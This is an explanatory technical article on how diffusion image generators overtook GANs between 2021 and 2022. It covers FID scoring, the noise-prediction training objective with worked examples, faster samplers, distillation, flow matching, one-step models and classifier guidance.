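# Diffusion Models and the Pace of Image Generation, 2021–2022, Compared with Transformers

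## Image generators before 2021 and how their pictures are scored

An image generator is a computer program that learns from a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. At the end of 2020, diffusion models were a minor line of research with good results on thumbnail-sized pictures. By the end of 2022, they had overtaken generative adversarial networks (GANs), previously the leading method, and powered DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which generate pictures from written descriptions.

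All of these systems are neural networks, which are formulas with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The error is easy to define in image recognition, because a photo labeled "dog" has a right answer. It is harder to define for a program that has to draw a dog, because countless pictures would do. The families of image generators differ mainly in what their designers use in place of a right answer.

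### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, put a second network there. The first network, the generator $G$, takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The second, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

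$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when real images $x$ get high probabilities. The second is high when generated images get low ones. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator so that it separates them better.
2. Generate a fresh batch, and adjust the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. The correction passes back through the discriminator, so the generator receives a specific signal about which changes to the picture would have raised the rating.

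Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture. The proof assumes that both networks can represent any function, which real networks cannot. Early in training, when the generated images are poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty and the second term goes flat, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from. To fix this, they had the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

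A trained GAN is fast because it produces a picture in one pass through the generator, but training one is hard. Goodfellow explained why in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017): each network's loss depends on parameters that only the other network's training can change. Training therefore has to find an equilibrium between the two networks, whereas ordinary training methods are designed to minimize a fixed loss.

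Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) give the best account of the resulting instability in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, which introduced BigGAN. They trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. Using eight times as many images per training step raised the Inception Score (an older quality measure, higher is better) by 46%. Their smaller baseline trained stably for a million steps, but their widest models collapsed after roughly 150,000 to 300,000, and the quality of their pictures dropped sharply. A penalty on the discriminator prevented collapse but lowered the Inception Score by 45%, so they let the models collapse and kept a copy from just before. On a private Google collection of 292 million images, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, so part of the instability may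 have come from ImageNet's modest size.

The other known fault is a lack of variety. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario", and later papers call it mode collapse, in which many different inputs $z$ lead to nearly the same picture. The training objective does little to prevent this, since the discriminator in its basic form rates pictures one at a time, and a generator that produces only a few kinds of dog can still score well if each picture is convincing. BigGAN's designers traded variety for quality with what they called the truncation trick. When generating pictures, they resampled any random input value that fell too far from zero, and a lower cut-off gave better but more similar pictures.

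DeepMind's BigGAN covered all of ImageNet's classes but generated dogs much better than crowds. BigGAN-deep, a later version four times as deep, scored better. The StyleGAN series from the chipmaker Nvidia instead used a separate model for each kind of subject, such as faces or bedrooms. Zentralwerkstatt's *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* (2022) notes that StyleGAN faces were the first generated images that people could not tell from photographs, at least in carefully aligned portraits.

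### Token-predicting models, transformers and U-Nets

Another way to make up for the lack of right answers in training is to borrow the method of language models. A token-predicting image model first compresses an image into a grid of codes, or tokens, from a fixed list, much as a text is a string of words from a vocabulary. A second network then learns to predict each code from the ones before it, so training has a right answer at every position and needs no adversary. To make a new picture, the model picks codes one after another, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. The original DALL·E worked this way, with the caption at the start of the sequence. Generation is slow because each code needs its own prediction.

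The predicting network is usually a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that language models have used since. In its core operation, attention, the network computes how relevant every other part of the input is to each part, then mixes in information from the others in those proportions. Information can therefore pass directly between distant parts, such as from the first word of a paragraph to the last or between opposite corners of an image. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts.

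Diffusion models of the period used a U-Net instead of a transformer. A U-Net is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so works mostly on neighbouring pixels. It shrinks the image in stages to a coarse summary, then enlarges it in stages. Shortcuts connect each stage on the way down to the stage of the same size on the way up, so that fine detail can bypass the coarse middle. The two designs were never completely separate, since the U-Net in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) already had attention at its 16×16 stage.

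### Scoring the pictures

Researchers needed a number that would rank generators, and from 2017 the standard one was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares two whole sets of images and never judges a single picture. The recipe runs every real training image, and 50,000 generated ones, through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. The activations near its last layer serve as a description of each image's content. The mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ summarize the descriptions of the generated set, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ those of the real set. Then

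$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures how differently the two sets spread around their averages. A lower score is better, and zero means the two summaries match.

With one feature instead of Inception-v3's 2,048, the covariance is just the variance $\sigma^2$, and the FID formula simplifies to $(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on this feature. A generator with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 scores $1 + 1 = 2$. A generator that draws the same average picture every time has mean 5 and standard deviation 0, so it scores $0 + 4 = 4$. A third with the correct standard deviation of 2 but a mean of 7 also scores 4, so FID alone does not show whether a generator lacks variety or has the wrong average.

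Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated or moved in the wrong direction. But FID depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for one model against the training images and 5.24 against held-out test images, so FIDs are comparable only when they are computed on the same dataset with the same procedure.

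To separate the faults that FID adds together, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, defined two further scores:

- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region that real images occupy. It measures whether the samples look real.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region that generated images occupy. It measures how much of the real variety the generator covers.

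A classifier converts 50,000 images of each kind to features. Each image is the centre of a sphere just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour of the same kind, and the region for each kind is the union of its spheres.

The paper's test shows why it helps to measure precision and recall separately. Among four versions of StyleGAN, two had almost the same FID, though one produced good faces with reduced variety and nearly all of the other's faces were of low quality. Precision clearly distinguished them. FID also didn't reveal BigGAN's lack of variety on ImageNet classes such as "Lemon" and "Broccoli", where its FID was good but its recall was very low. Real lemons vary little, so missing most of that variation barely affected FID.

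A text-to-image system has no fixed list of classes to work from, so testers usually give it captions from COCO, a Microsoft collection of about 123,000 photographs, each with five captions written by people. They generate pictures from a sample of these captions, commonly 30,000, and compute the FID between those pictures and COCO's photographs. A "zero-shot" score means that the developers did not train the system on COCO. The FID compares whole sets of pictures, so a system can score well even if some pictures don't match their captions, as long as the set looks right overall.

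Developers also ask people to judge images directly, partly because *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found cases where FID and human judges disagreed. In a paired comparison, raters see two images from two systems and pick the better one. If each system is picked 50% of the time, the result is a tie. Text-to-image studies usually ask separately which image looks more realistic and which fits the caption better. Yang and colleagues had 100 people compare paired images from GANs with nearly equal FIDs, a situation in which such a test is worth the effort.

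### Where the field stood at the end of 2020

GANs then held the best scores on most image tasks, as Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) acknowledged in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Diffusion models led on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures, where Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) set the record in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. GANs did better on the 256×256 scenes of the LSUN collection, with FIDs about half those of diffusion models.

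| Dataset and image size | Best GAN listed (FID) | Diffusion model (FID) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32, no labels | StyleGAN2-ADA, 2.92 | 2.20 | Song and colleagues |
| LSUN churches, 256×256 | StyleGAN2, 3.86 | 7.89 | Ho and colleagues |
| LSUN bedrooms, 256×256 | StyleGAN, 2.35 | 4.89 | Dhariwal and Nichol |
| LSUN cats, 256×256 | StyleGAN2, 7.25 | 17.1 | Dhariwal and Nichol |
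| ImageNet, 256×256 | BigGAN-deep, 6.95 | 12.26 (February 2021) | Dhariwal and Nichol |

The ImageNet figure for diffusion is the score of the model in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), by the same two researchers. Token-predicting models were further behind on that dataset. VQ-VAE-2, a strong one from 2019, scored 31.11.

Recall complicates the ranking. On ImageNet at 256×256, BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of only 0.28, while the February 2021 diffusion model had 0.70 and 0.62. The GAN's individual pictures looked more convincing, but they left out most of the variety in the real photographs. Diffusion models did not always have higher recall, though, since on LSUN bedrooms StyleGAN had 0.48 and the 2020 diffusion model had 0.45.

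Slow sampling was a major disadvantage of diffusion models. Ho and colleagues' model needed 1,000 passes through its network to generate one picture, while a GAN needs only one. Song and colleagues reduced the number of passes but acknowledged that their samplers were still slower than GANs.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) A chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second does about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in ten days, and 256 such chips together do about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$. Counting FLOP lets researchers ask how much of an improvement came from more compute and how much from a better method. The count excludes the compute used to generate images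 after training.

### Main systems, January 2021 to December 2022

- January 2021: DALL·E (OpenAI)
- January 2021: CLIP (OpenAI)
- February 2021: Improved DDPM (OpenAI)
- May 2021: ADM, or guided diffusion (OpenAI)
- July 2021: DALL·E mini (independent developers)
- December 2021: GLIDE (OpenAI)
- December 2021: latent diffusion (LMU Munich and Runway)
- February 2022: StyleGAN-XL (University of Tübingen)
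- April 2022: DALL·E 2 (OpenAI)
- May 2022: Imagen (Google)
- June 2022: Parti (Google)
- July 2022: Midjourney, open beta (Midjourney)
- August 2022: Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, with LMU Munich and Runway)
- August 2022: DreamBooth (Google)
- November 2022: Stable Diffusion 2.0 (Stability AI)
- December 2022: DiT, the diffusion transformer (UC Berkeley and New York University)

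## How a diffusion model learns to remove noise and draws a picture

### Three papers, 2015 to 2020

The idea for diffusion models came from physics. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed adding random noise to a picture a little at a time until only noise remains, and training a model to reverse the process. Small steps make this feasible because, when each one adds only a little Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow a bell curve), the step that undoes it is also Gaussian. The model therefore has to predict only the centre and width of a bell curve at each step. This is regression, the ordinary task of predicting numbers that have a right answer.

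In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested diffusion models on a spiral of points, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and photographs of bark and dead leaves. They mainly wanted a model that gives real data a high probability, and attractive pictures were secondary. Five years later, Ho and colleagues still knew of no earlier demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality pictures.

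Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, arrived at nearly the same method in a different way. They wanted a network that takes any picture and outputs the direction in which small changes to the pixels would make it more probable, which statisticians call the score. A program can then generate a picture by starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them slightly in that direction, adding a little fresh noise each time.

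This failed on ordinary images, which fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The network has no training examples in the region where generation starts, so its directions there are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the training loss fluctuated irregularly until Song and Ermon added noise too faint for people to see, after which it converged. When one-fifth of the data sat in one cluster and four-fifths in another, the procedure also could not recover the ratio, because the score inside each cluster is the same whatever the cluster's share. To fix these problems, they added noise at several strengths, trained one network on all of them, and generated images by starting at the strongest noise and working down. This recovered the right proportions and gave an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10 without a discriminator.

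In 2020 Ho and colleagues showed that fitting the 2015 chain of steps and fitting the 2019 score amount to the same regression if the network predicts the noise in a picture. They then simplified the loss by dropping the weight that the theory gives each noise level. With their settings, those weights would have counted the second-faintest of 1,000 levels about fifty times as much as level 260, where the mixture is half noise. Dropping them shifted training toward heavy noise, where the task is harder.

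FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.51 to 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 scored by the version of StyleGAN2-ADA available at the time. Nearly all of the gain came from dropping the weights from the training loss. With the weights, predicting the noise did no better than the older method of predicting the centre of the next bell curve, which scored 13.22. The new model was slightly worse on the theory's own measure, needing up to 3.75 bits per colour value to encode test pictures, compared with 3.70 before. A transformer that predicts pixels in order needed 2.80. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of their model's bits described differences that people cannot see, which is why a model could score worse on this measure and still draw better pictures.

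### One training step, with numbers

Training repeats a short recipe:

1. Take a training picture $x_0$, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 (black) to 1 (white).
2. Pick one of the 1,000 noise levels at random. Each level $t$ has a number $a$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the picture survives.
3. Draw the noise $e$, one random number for each pixel value.
4. Mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,e$$

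5. Give the network $x_t$ and $t$, and have it output a prediction $\hat e$ of the noise.
6. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared error $\|e - \hat e\|^2$.

The square roots keep the spread of pixel values roughly constant across noise levels. In the 2020 schedule, $a$ starts at 0.9999, passes 0.5 near level 260 and ends at about 0.00004, when almost nothing of the picture is left.

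Take one pixel with $x_0 = 0.8$, a light grey, at the level where $a = 0.5$, and suppose that the noise drawn is $e = -0.4$. Both square roots are 0.707, so $x_t = 0.707 \times 0.8 - 0.707 \times 0.4 \approx 0.283$. Suppose the network predicts $-0.3$. Its squared error on this pixel is $(-0.4 + 0.3)^2 = 0.01$. The same prediction implies a value for the clean pixel, which one gets by solving the mixing formula for $x_0$:

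$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat e}{\sqrt{a}} = \frac{0.283 + 0.212}{0.707} \approx 0.7$$

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the network has put the pixel at about 217 when it was really 230.

The network can't make this prediction from the number 0.283 alone, since it fits a bright pixel under dark noise as well as a grey pixel under almost none. It also needs the surrounding pixels. Real pictures have edges, skies and fur, which noise lacks, and the network learns to tell the two apart. When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could have produced the same $x_t$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then their average, which looks blurry, so a diffusion model can't go from noise to a finished picture in one step.

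### What a fixed target changed

A GAN's generator trains against a discriminator that keeps changing. A diffusion model is trained to predict noise that the program has just drawn at random, and later training doesn't change that target. Dhariwal and Nichol call this "a stationary training objective". It made research easier. Researchers can enlarge the network without having to rebalance it against a discriminator. They can also use the loss to compare models, which, as Song and Ermon pointed out, they can't do with a GAN's loss. And each training example takes only one pass through the network, even if the finished model needs 1,000 passes to draw a picture.

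The objective also works against mode collapse. Every training picture contributes to the loss, so a network that handles one kind of picture badly has a higher loss. Dhariwal and Nichol compared random samples from their diffusion model with BigGAN-deep's and found that only the diffusion samples included single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads and cheeseburgers at several angles.

The third advantage, which took longer to show, is that a sampler can be replaced without retraining the network. The loss depends only on pairs of a noisy picture and its noise, not on the route from pure noise to a finished picture. People who had never trained a large model could therefore invent a better sampler and apply it to networks that others had trained, while the owners of those networks worked on better training. Most of the progress in speed up to mid-2022 came this way.

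GANs might have got as far with the same effort. Dhariwal and Nichol thought that part of the GANs' lead in 2020 came from years of refining GAN networks, which nobody had yet done for diffusion networks.

### From 1,000 steps to ten

To draw a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the trained network repeatedly. At each step it uses the predicted noise $\hat e$ to estimate the clean picture $\hat x_0$, then mixes that estimate with noise again at a lower level, with a larger value $a'$:

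$$x_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{a'}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-a'-s^2}\;\hat e + s\,z$$

Here $z$ is fresh random noise and $s$ sets its amount. With $s = 0$, moving the pixel above from $a = 0.5$ to $a' = 0.9$ gives $0.949 \times 0.7 - 0.316 \times 0.3 \approx 0.569$. The estimate of the clean picture improves as the noise decreases, with large shapes settling first and fine details last.

Ho and colleagues went through all 1,000 noise levels to generate a picture, adding fresh noise at each step. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020), which introduced the DDIM sampler, reports that generating 50,000 pictures of 32×32 pixels this way took about 20 hours on a single Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, compared with less than a minute for a GAN. At 256×256, it estimates that the same number would take nearly 1,000 hours, or more than a minute per picture.

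DDIM uses the fact that the training loss depends only on the mixture at each noise level, not on how one level leads to the next. A sampler can therefore skip levels without retraining the network. Song, Meng and Ermon also set $s$ to zero, so sampling adds no fresh noise and the starting noise fully determines the picture. The same starting noise gives much the same picture at 20 steps as at 1,000, apart from details.

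On CIFAR-10, DDIM had an FID (lower is better) of 4.67 at 50 steps and 4.04 at 1,000. Ho and colleagues' sampler was better at 1,000 steps, with 3.17, but far worse with few steps, scoring 367 at 10 steps against DDIM's 13.36. Song, Meng and Ermon judged DDIM's results at 20 to 100 steps comparable to those at 1,000. That is generous, because on 64×64 pictures of faces its FID nearly doubled, from 3.51 at 1,000 steps to 6.53 at 100.

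Nichol and Dhariwal had meanwhile trained networks to output the amount of fresh noise as well, which Ho and colleagues had found unstable, and this too made shorter sampling possible. By May 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol could draw 256×256 ImageNet pictures in 25 DDIM steps using guidance, a method that pushes each picture toward its label. The FID was 5.44, against 4.59 at 250 steps and 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, so cutting the steps tenfold raised the FID by less than one point and still left the diffusion model ahead of the GAN. The increase was also below one point at 512×512 (from 7.72 to 8.41), but at 128×128 the FID doubled, from 2.97 to 5.98.

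The fast solvers of 2022 went further by treating sampling as a problem in numerical mathematics. In the same year as DDIM, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had shown that the random path from noise to picture has a smooth counterpart, an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that produces the same distribution of pictures at each noise level. At each point, the network gives the direction to move. The sampler takes a step in that direction and runs the network again, but long steps stray from a curved path. A smooth path still allows longer steps than a random one, because randomness limits the step size. General-purpose ODE methods needed about 60 passes through the network to match a 1,000-step random sampler.

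*DPM-Solver* (2022) exploits the shape of this particular equation. Part of it is linear in the picture, and that part has an exact solution, so the solver has to approximate only the part that involves the network:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_s}}\;x_s - \sqrt{a_t}\int_{\lambda_s}^{\lambda_t} e^{-\lambda}\,\hat e\; d\lambda$$

The subscript $s$ marks the current level and $t$ the next, $\lambda$ is the logarithm of $\sqrt{a}/\sqrt{1-a}$, and the $e$ in $e^{-\lambda}$ is the usual mathematical constant. Treating the network's output $\hat e$ as constant over the step gives exactly the DDIM update. Higher-order versions of the solver also estimate how $\hat e$ changes during the step. This takes an extra pass or two per step but allows longer steps, so the solver needs fewer passes overall. On CIFAR-10 the solver reached an FID of 4.70 with 10 passes and 2.87 with 20. Earlier samplers that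 needed no retraining took about 50 passes to make good pictures.

### Training a network to skip steps

Below about ten steps, better mathematics stopped helping much, and researchers went back to training. In *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, Salimans and Ho (2022) trained a copy of a diffusion model (the student) to do in one step what the original (the teacher) does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next copy, so each round halves the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, they went from 8,192 steps to 4 in eleven rounds of 50,000 parameter updates each. All the rounds together took no more computation than training the original model.

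Many clean pictures fit a given noisy one, so the teacher could only learn to predict a blurred average of them. The student learns to match the result of two teacher steps, which is always the same from a given starting point, so it has one exact target and can make sharper predictions.

Salimans and Ho also had to change what the network predicts. For the worked pixel at a heavy noise level, with $a = 0.01$, the same small error in the predicted noise, −0.3 instead of −0.4, puts the clean pixel at about −0.2 instead of 0.8, because the formula divides by $\sqrt{a}$. Over hundreds of steps, later predictions correct such errors, but with only four steps they have little chance to do so. Having the network predict the clean picture, or a blend of picture and noise, solved this problem.

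| CIFAR-10 FID by number of steps | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler of Ho and colleagues (2020) | 3.17 | 32.72 | 133.37 | 367.43 | – | – |
| DDIM (2020) | 4.04 | 4.67 | 6.84 | 13.36 | – | – |
| DPM-Solver (2022) | – | – | 2.87 | 4.70 | – | – |
| Progressive distillation (2022) | – | – | – | – | 3.00 | 9.12 |

The top two rows use the same trained network and the other two use different ones, so only the large differences down a column are meaningful. Distillation reduced quality very little down to 4 steps (8 steps scored 2.57) and a good deal below that, scoring 4.51 at 2 steps.

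Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL·E 2 use a form of guidance that runs two predictions at every step, one with the caption and one without, and progressive distillation could not handle the pair. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng, Rombach and colleagues, October 2022) solved this by first training one network to reproduce the combined output of the two predictions, with the strength of guidance as an extra input, and then repeatedly halving the number of steps, as in progressive distillation. On 64×64 ImageNet pictures with mild guidance, the distilled model reached an FID of 2.17 in four steps and 14.85 in one, where lower is better. The teacher scored 2.36 with 1,024 steps of two passes each.

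Without guidance, the student did not match the teacher in four steps (FID 4.14 against 2.92) and needed eight or more. Guidance reduces variety, which perhaps leaves less for a short sampler to get wrong. Meng and colleagues also distilled Stable Diffusion, which then drew 512×512 pictures from captions in 2 to 4 steps. The combining stage took only 3,000 parameter updates, very few for a model of that size. Within about two years of the 1,000-step model, researchers had cut the number of steps more than two-hundredfold, with little increase in FID for guided pictures.

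Consistency models, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2023, do not rely on repeatedly halving the number of steps. Every point on one smooth path from noise to picture leads to the same final picture, so a network that jumps straight to the end should produce that picture from any point on the path. Training pushes the network's predictions at neighbouring points to agree. At the clean end the correct prediction is the picture itself, and training gradually extends correct predictions from there back to pure noise. The trained network can draw a picture in one step, or in more if the user adds noise to the result and has the network clean it again.

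### Flow matching

In autumn 2022 several groups proposed a simpler version of the training objective, which now goes by the name of flow matching. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, with a time $t$ that runs from 0 (picture) to 1 (noise):

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,e$$

The network predicts the velocity $e - x_0$, which is the direction and speed at which $x_t$ moves along that line. Training again minimizes the squared error. For the pixel above at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and the velocity is $-0.4 - 0.8 = -1.2$. To go back from $t = 0.5$ to 0, we subtract $0.5 \times (-1.2)$ from 0.2, which gives the clean pixel, 0.8. To draw a picture, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities back to $t = 0$.

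This is still essentially the 2020 objective, since $x_t$ and the velocity together determine both the noise and the picture. Salimans and Ho's blend was already almost a velocity. The newer form is more convenient because nobody has to design a schedule of 1,000 values for $a$, the target stays informative at pure noise, where noise prediction breaks down, and straighter paths can be followed accurately in longer steps.

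Flow matching also improves image quality modestly. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer from 2022, and SiT-XL/2, its flow-matching counterpart from 2024, use the same network design. On ImageNet at 256×256 with 250 steps, SiT has an FID of 2.06 and DiT 2.27, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs both train with flow matching, and the 2020 form is now used mainly in older models.

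Two training targets can be algebraically equivalent without being equally easy to learn. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compared networks that output a velocity with networks that output a clean picture, which is converted to a velocity during training. At 64×64 pixels the two performed about equally, with FIDs of 3.82 and 3.80. At 256×256, where the network handled the picture in blocks of 768 numbers, the picture version scored 9.56, while the velocity version failed completely at 164.89. Ho and colleagues had found in 2020 that predicting the clean picture gave worse results, so the best target evidently depends on the rest of the design.

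### One step

A network trained on straight lines between noise and pictures still cannot draw a good picture in a single jump. Each line joins one picture to one sample of noise, but lines from many pictures cross at every point, and the network learns their average direction. At pure noise, that direction leads to the average of all the training pictures, so a single jump produces a blur. MeanFlow, a method from 2025, trains the network to predict the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path, which is what a long jump needs.

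One-step methods advanced quickly from there. In June, *CrossFlow* (2026) reported an FID of 1.72 for iMF, an improved MeanFlow, and 1.62 for its own model, which maps noise straight to pixels without a separate decoder. In May, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) had reached 1.29, and 1.52 with a generator of only 133 million parameters. In September, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 using a few steps instead of one.

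| Model | Year | Steps | FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 2018 | 1 | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's model | 2021 | 250 | 4.59 |
| The same model with DDIM | 2021 | 25 | 5.44 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2022 | 250 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2024 | 250 | 2.06 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| CrossFlow-XL | 2026 | 1 | 1.62 |
| W-Flow XL (Wasserstein gradient flows) | 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |

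One-step models now do better on this score than the 250-step models of 2022 and 2024, partly because they use newer training methods.

Some of these fast methods also give up the fixed training target that helped make diffusion easy to train. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) turns the SiT-XL/2 network into a generator that needs at most four steps, and using more than four did not improve its FID. During training, a second network tracks the generator's current output and receives four updates for each update of the generator. The generator's target therefore moves, much as it does in a GAN. However, the generator starts from a finished diffusion model, so the difficult part of the learning has already happened against a fixed target.

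Scores at this level need careful interpretation. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion* (2026) compared fast and slow models with the same number of steps and guidance, and found clear distortions in pictures from both MeanFlow and iMF despite their low FIDs. It also found that adding steps and adding guidance move different quality measures in opposite directions, so a comparison that fixes neither setting can favour almost any model.

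Some developers now train models directly on a Fréchet distance, the kind of quantity that FID measures. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) describes one such model that scored better than held-out real photographs on the features of Inception-v3, the network behind FID, and calls this gaming a single feature space. Generated images cannot be more realistic than real photographs, so a lower FID in this range is weak evidence of better pictures. The paper instead combines scores from fourteen image networks. Its own one-step model had the best combined score and ranked first on nine of the networks, but on Inception-v3 it scored worse than the model trained on the Fréchet distance.

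## Guidance: trading variety for quality, and the first win over GANs

In May 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol, both at OpenAI, suspected two reasons why diffusion models still trailed GANs on large, varied datasets such as ImageNet. The networks were less refined, and diffusion models had nothing like BigGAN's truncation trick for giving up variety to gain quality. Dhariwal and Nichol worked on the two problems separately, so their results show how much each one mattered.

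### Changes to the network

Dhariwal and Nichol began with a U-Net close to the 2020 design and changed one thing at a time, retraining the network on ImageNet at 128×128 each time. The unchanged network had an FID of 15.33 after 700,000 parameter updates and 13.21 after 1.2 million.

| Change to the U-Net | FID change, 700,000 updates | FID change, 1.2 million updates |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, each narrower | −0.21 | −0.48 |
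| Four attention heads instead of one | −0.54 | −0.82 |
| Attention at the 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 stages, not only 16×16 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| BigGAN's layers for shrinking and enlarging the image | −1.20 | −1.21 |
| Scaling each block's output by 1/√2 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Heads, extra attention and BigGAN layers together | −3.14 | −3.00 |

An attention head is one set of relevance weights, so a network with four heads can relate the parts of a picture in four ways at once. At 1.2 million updates, the three changes in the last row lowered FID by amounts that add up to 2.69 when tested separately and by 3.00 when combined, so they reinforced each other slightly. Dhariwal and Nichol left out extra layers, which also helped, because they slowed training so much that a wider network reached the same FID sooner.

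The network has to know the noise level and the class label, and the 2020 design added this information to the activations. Using it to scale and shift the activations instead, as they had already done in earlier models, gave an FID of 13.06, against 15.08 for adding. That improvement was larger than the one from any single change in the table, though smaller than the three combined. Much of the progress in catching up with GANs came from borrowed ideas. StyleGAN had a similar layer, the most useful single change in the table came from BigGAN, and multiple attention heads came from transformers.

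The better network beat GANs on several datasets without guidance. On LSUN at 256×256, its FID was 1.90 on bedrooms (StyleGAN 2.35), 2.57 on horses (StyleGAN2 3.84) and 5.57 on cats (StyleGAN2 7.25). On ImageNet, it beat BigGAN-deep easily at 64×64 and barely at 128×128, 5.91 to 6.02. It lost at 256×256, 10.94 to 6.95, and by a wider margin at 512×512, 23.24 to 8.43.

### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol tried to trade variety for quality by reducing the randomness in sampling. They shrank the noise that the sampler adds and, separately, scaled up the network's predictions. Both methods gave blurry, smooth pictures with low precision and low recall.

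What worked was a second network. They trained a classifier on noisy pictures, so that at any noise level it outputs the probability $p(y|x_t)$ that the noisy picture $x_t$ belongs to class $y$. The gradient of this probability gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture given its class is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y|x_t)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the sampler can add the classifier's gradient to the direction in which the diffusion model was already moving the picture. For a network that predicts noise $e$, this comes to

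$$\hat e = e - s\sqrt{1-a}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

where $a$ is the noise-level number from the training recipe and $s$ is the guidance scale. The sampler then uses $\hat e$ wherever it would have used $e$.

Bayes' rule gives $s = 1$. With a diffusion model trained without labels, this setting produced images that didn't look like the intended class, even though the classifier gave that class a probability of around 50%. Raising $s$ to 10 increased the probabilities to nearly 100% and cut the FID from 33.0 to 12.0.

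Guidance at scale $s$ amounts to raising $p(y|x_t)$ to the power $s$. Suppose the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6. At $s = 1$ this favours the first by a factor of 1.5, and at $s = 10$ by about 58. At a large scale, the sampler therefore draws mostly the pictures that are easiest to classify. These tend to be clear and typical, so quality rises and variety falls.

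The best results came from guiding a diffusion model that already used labels. This is the comparison on ImageNet at 256×256:

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with upsampling | 7.49 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance, $s = 1$ | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
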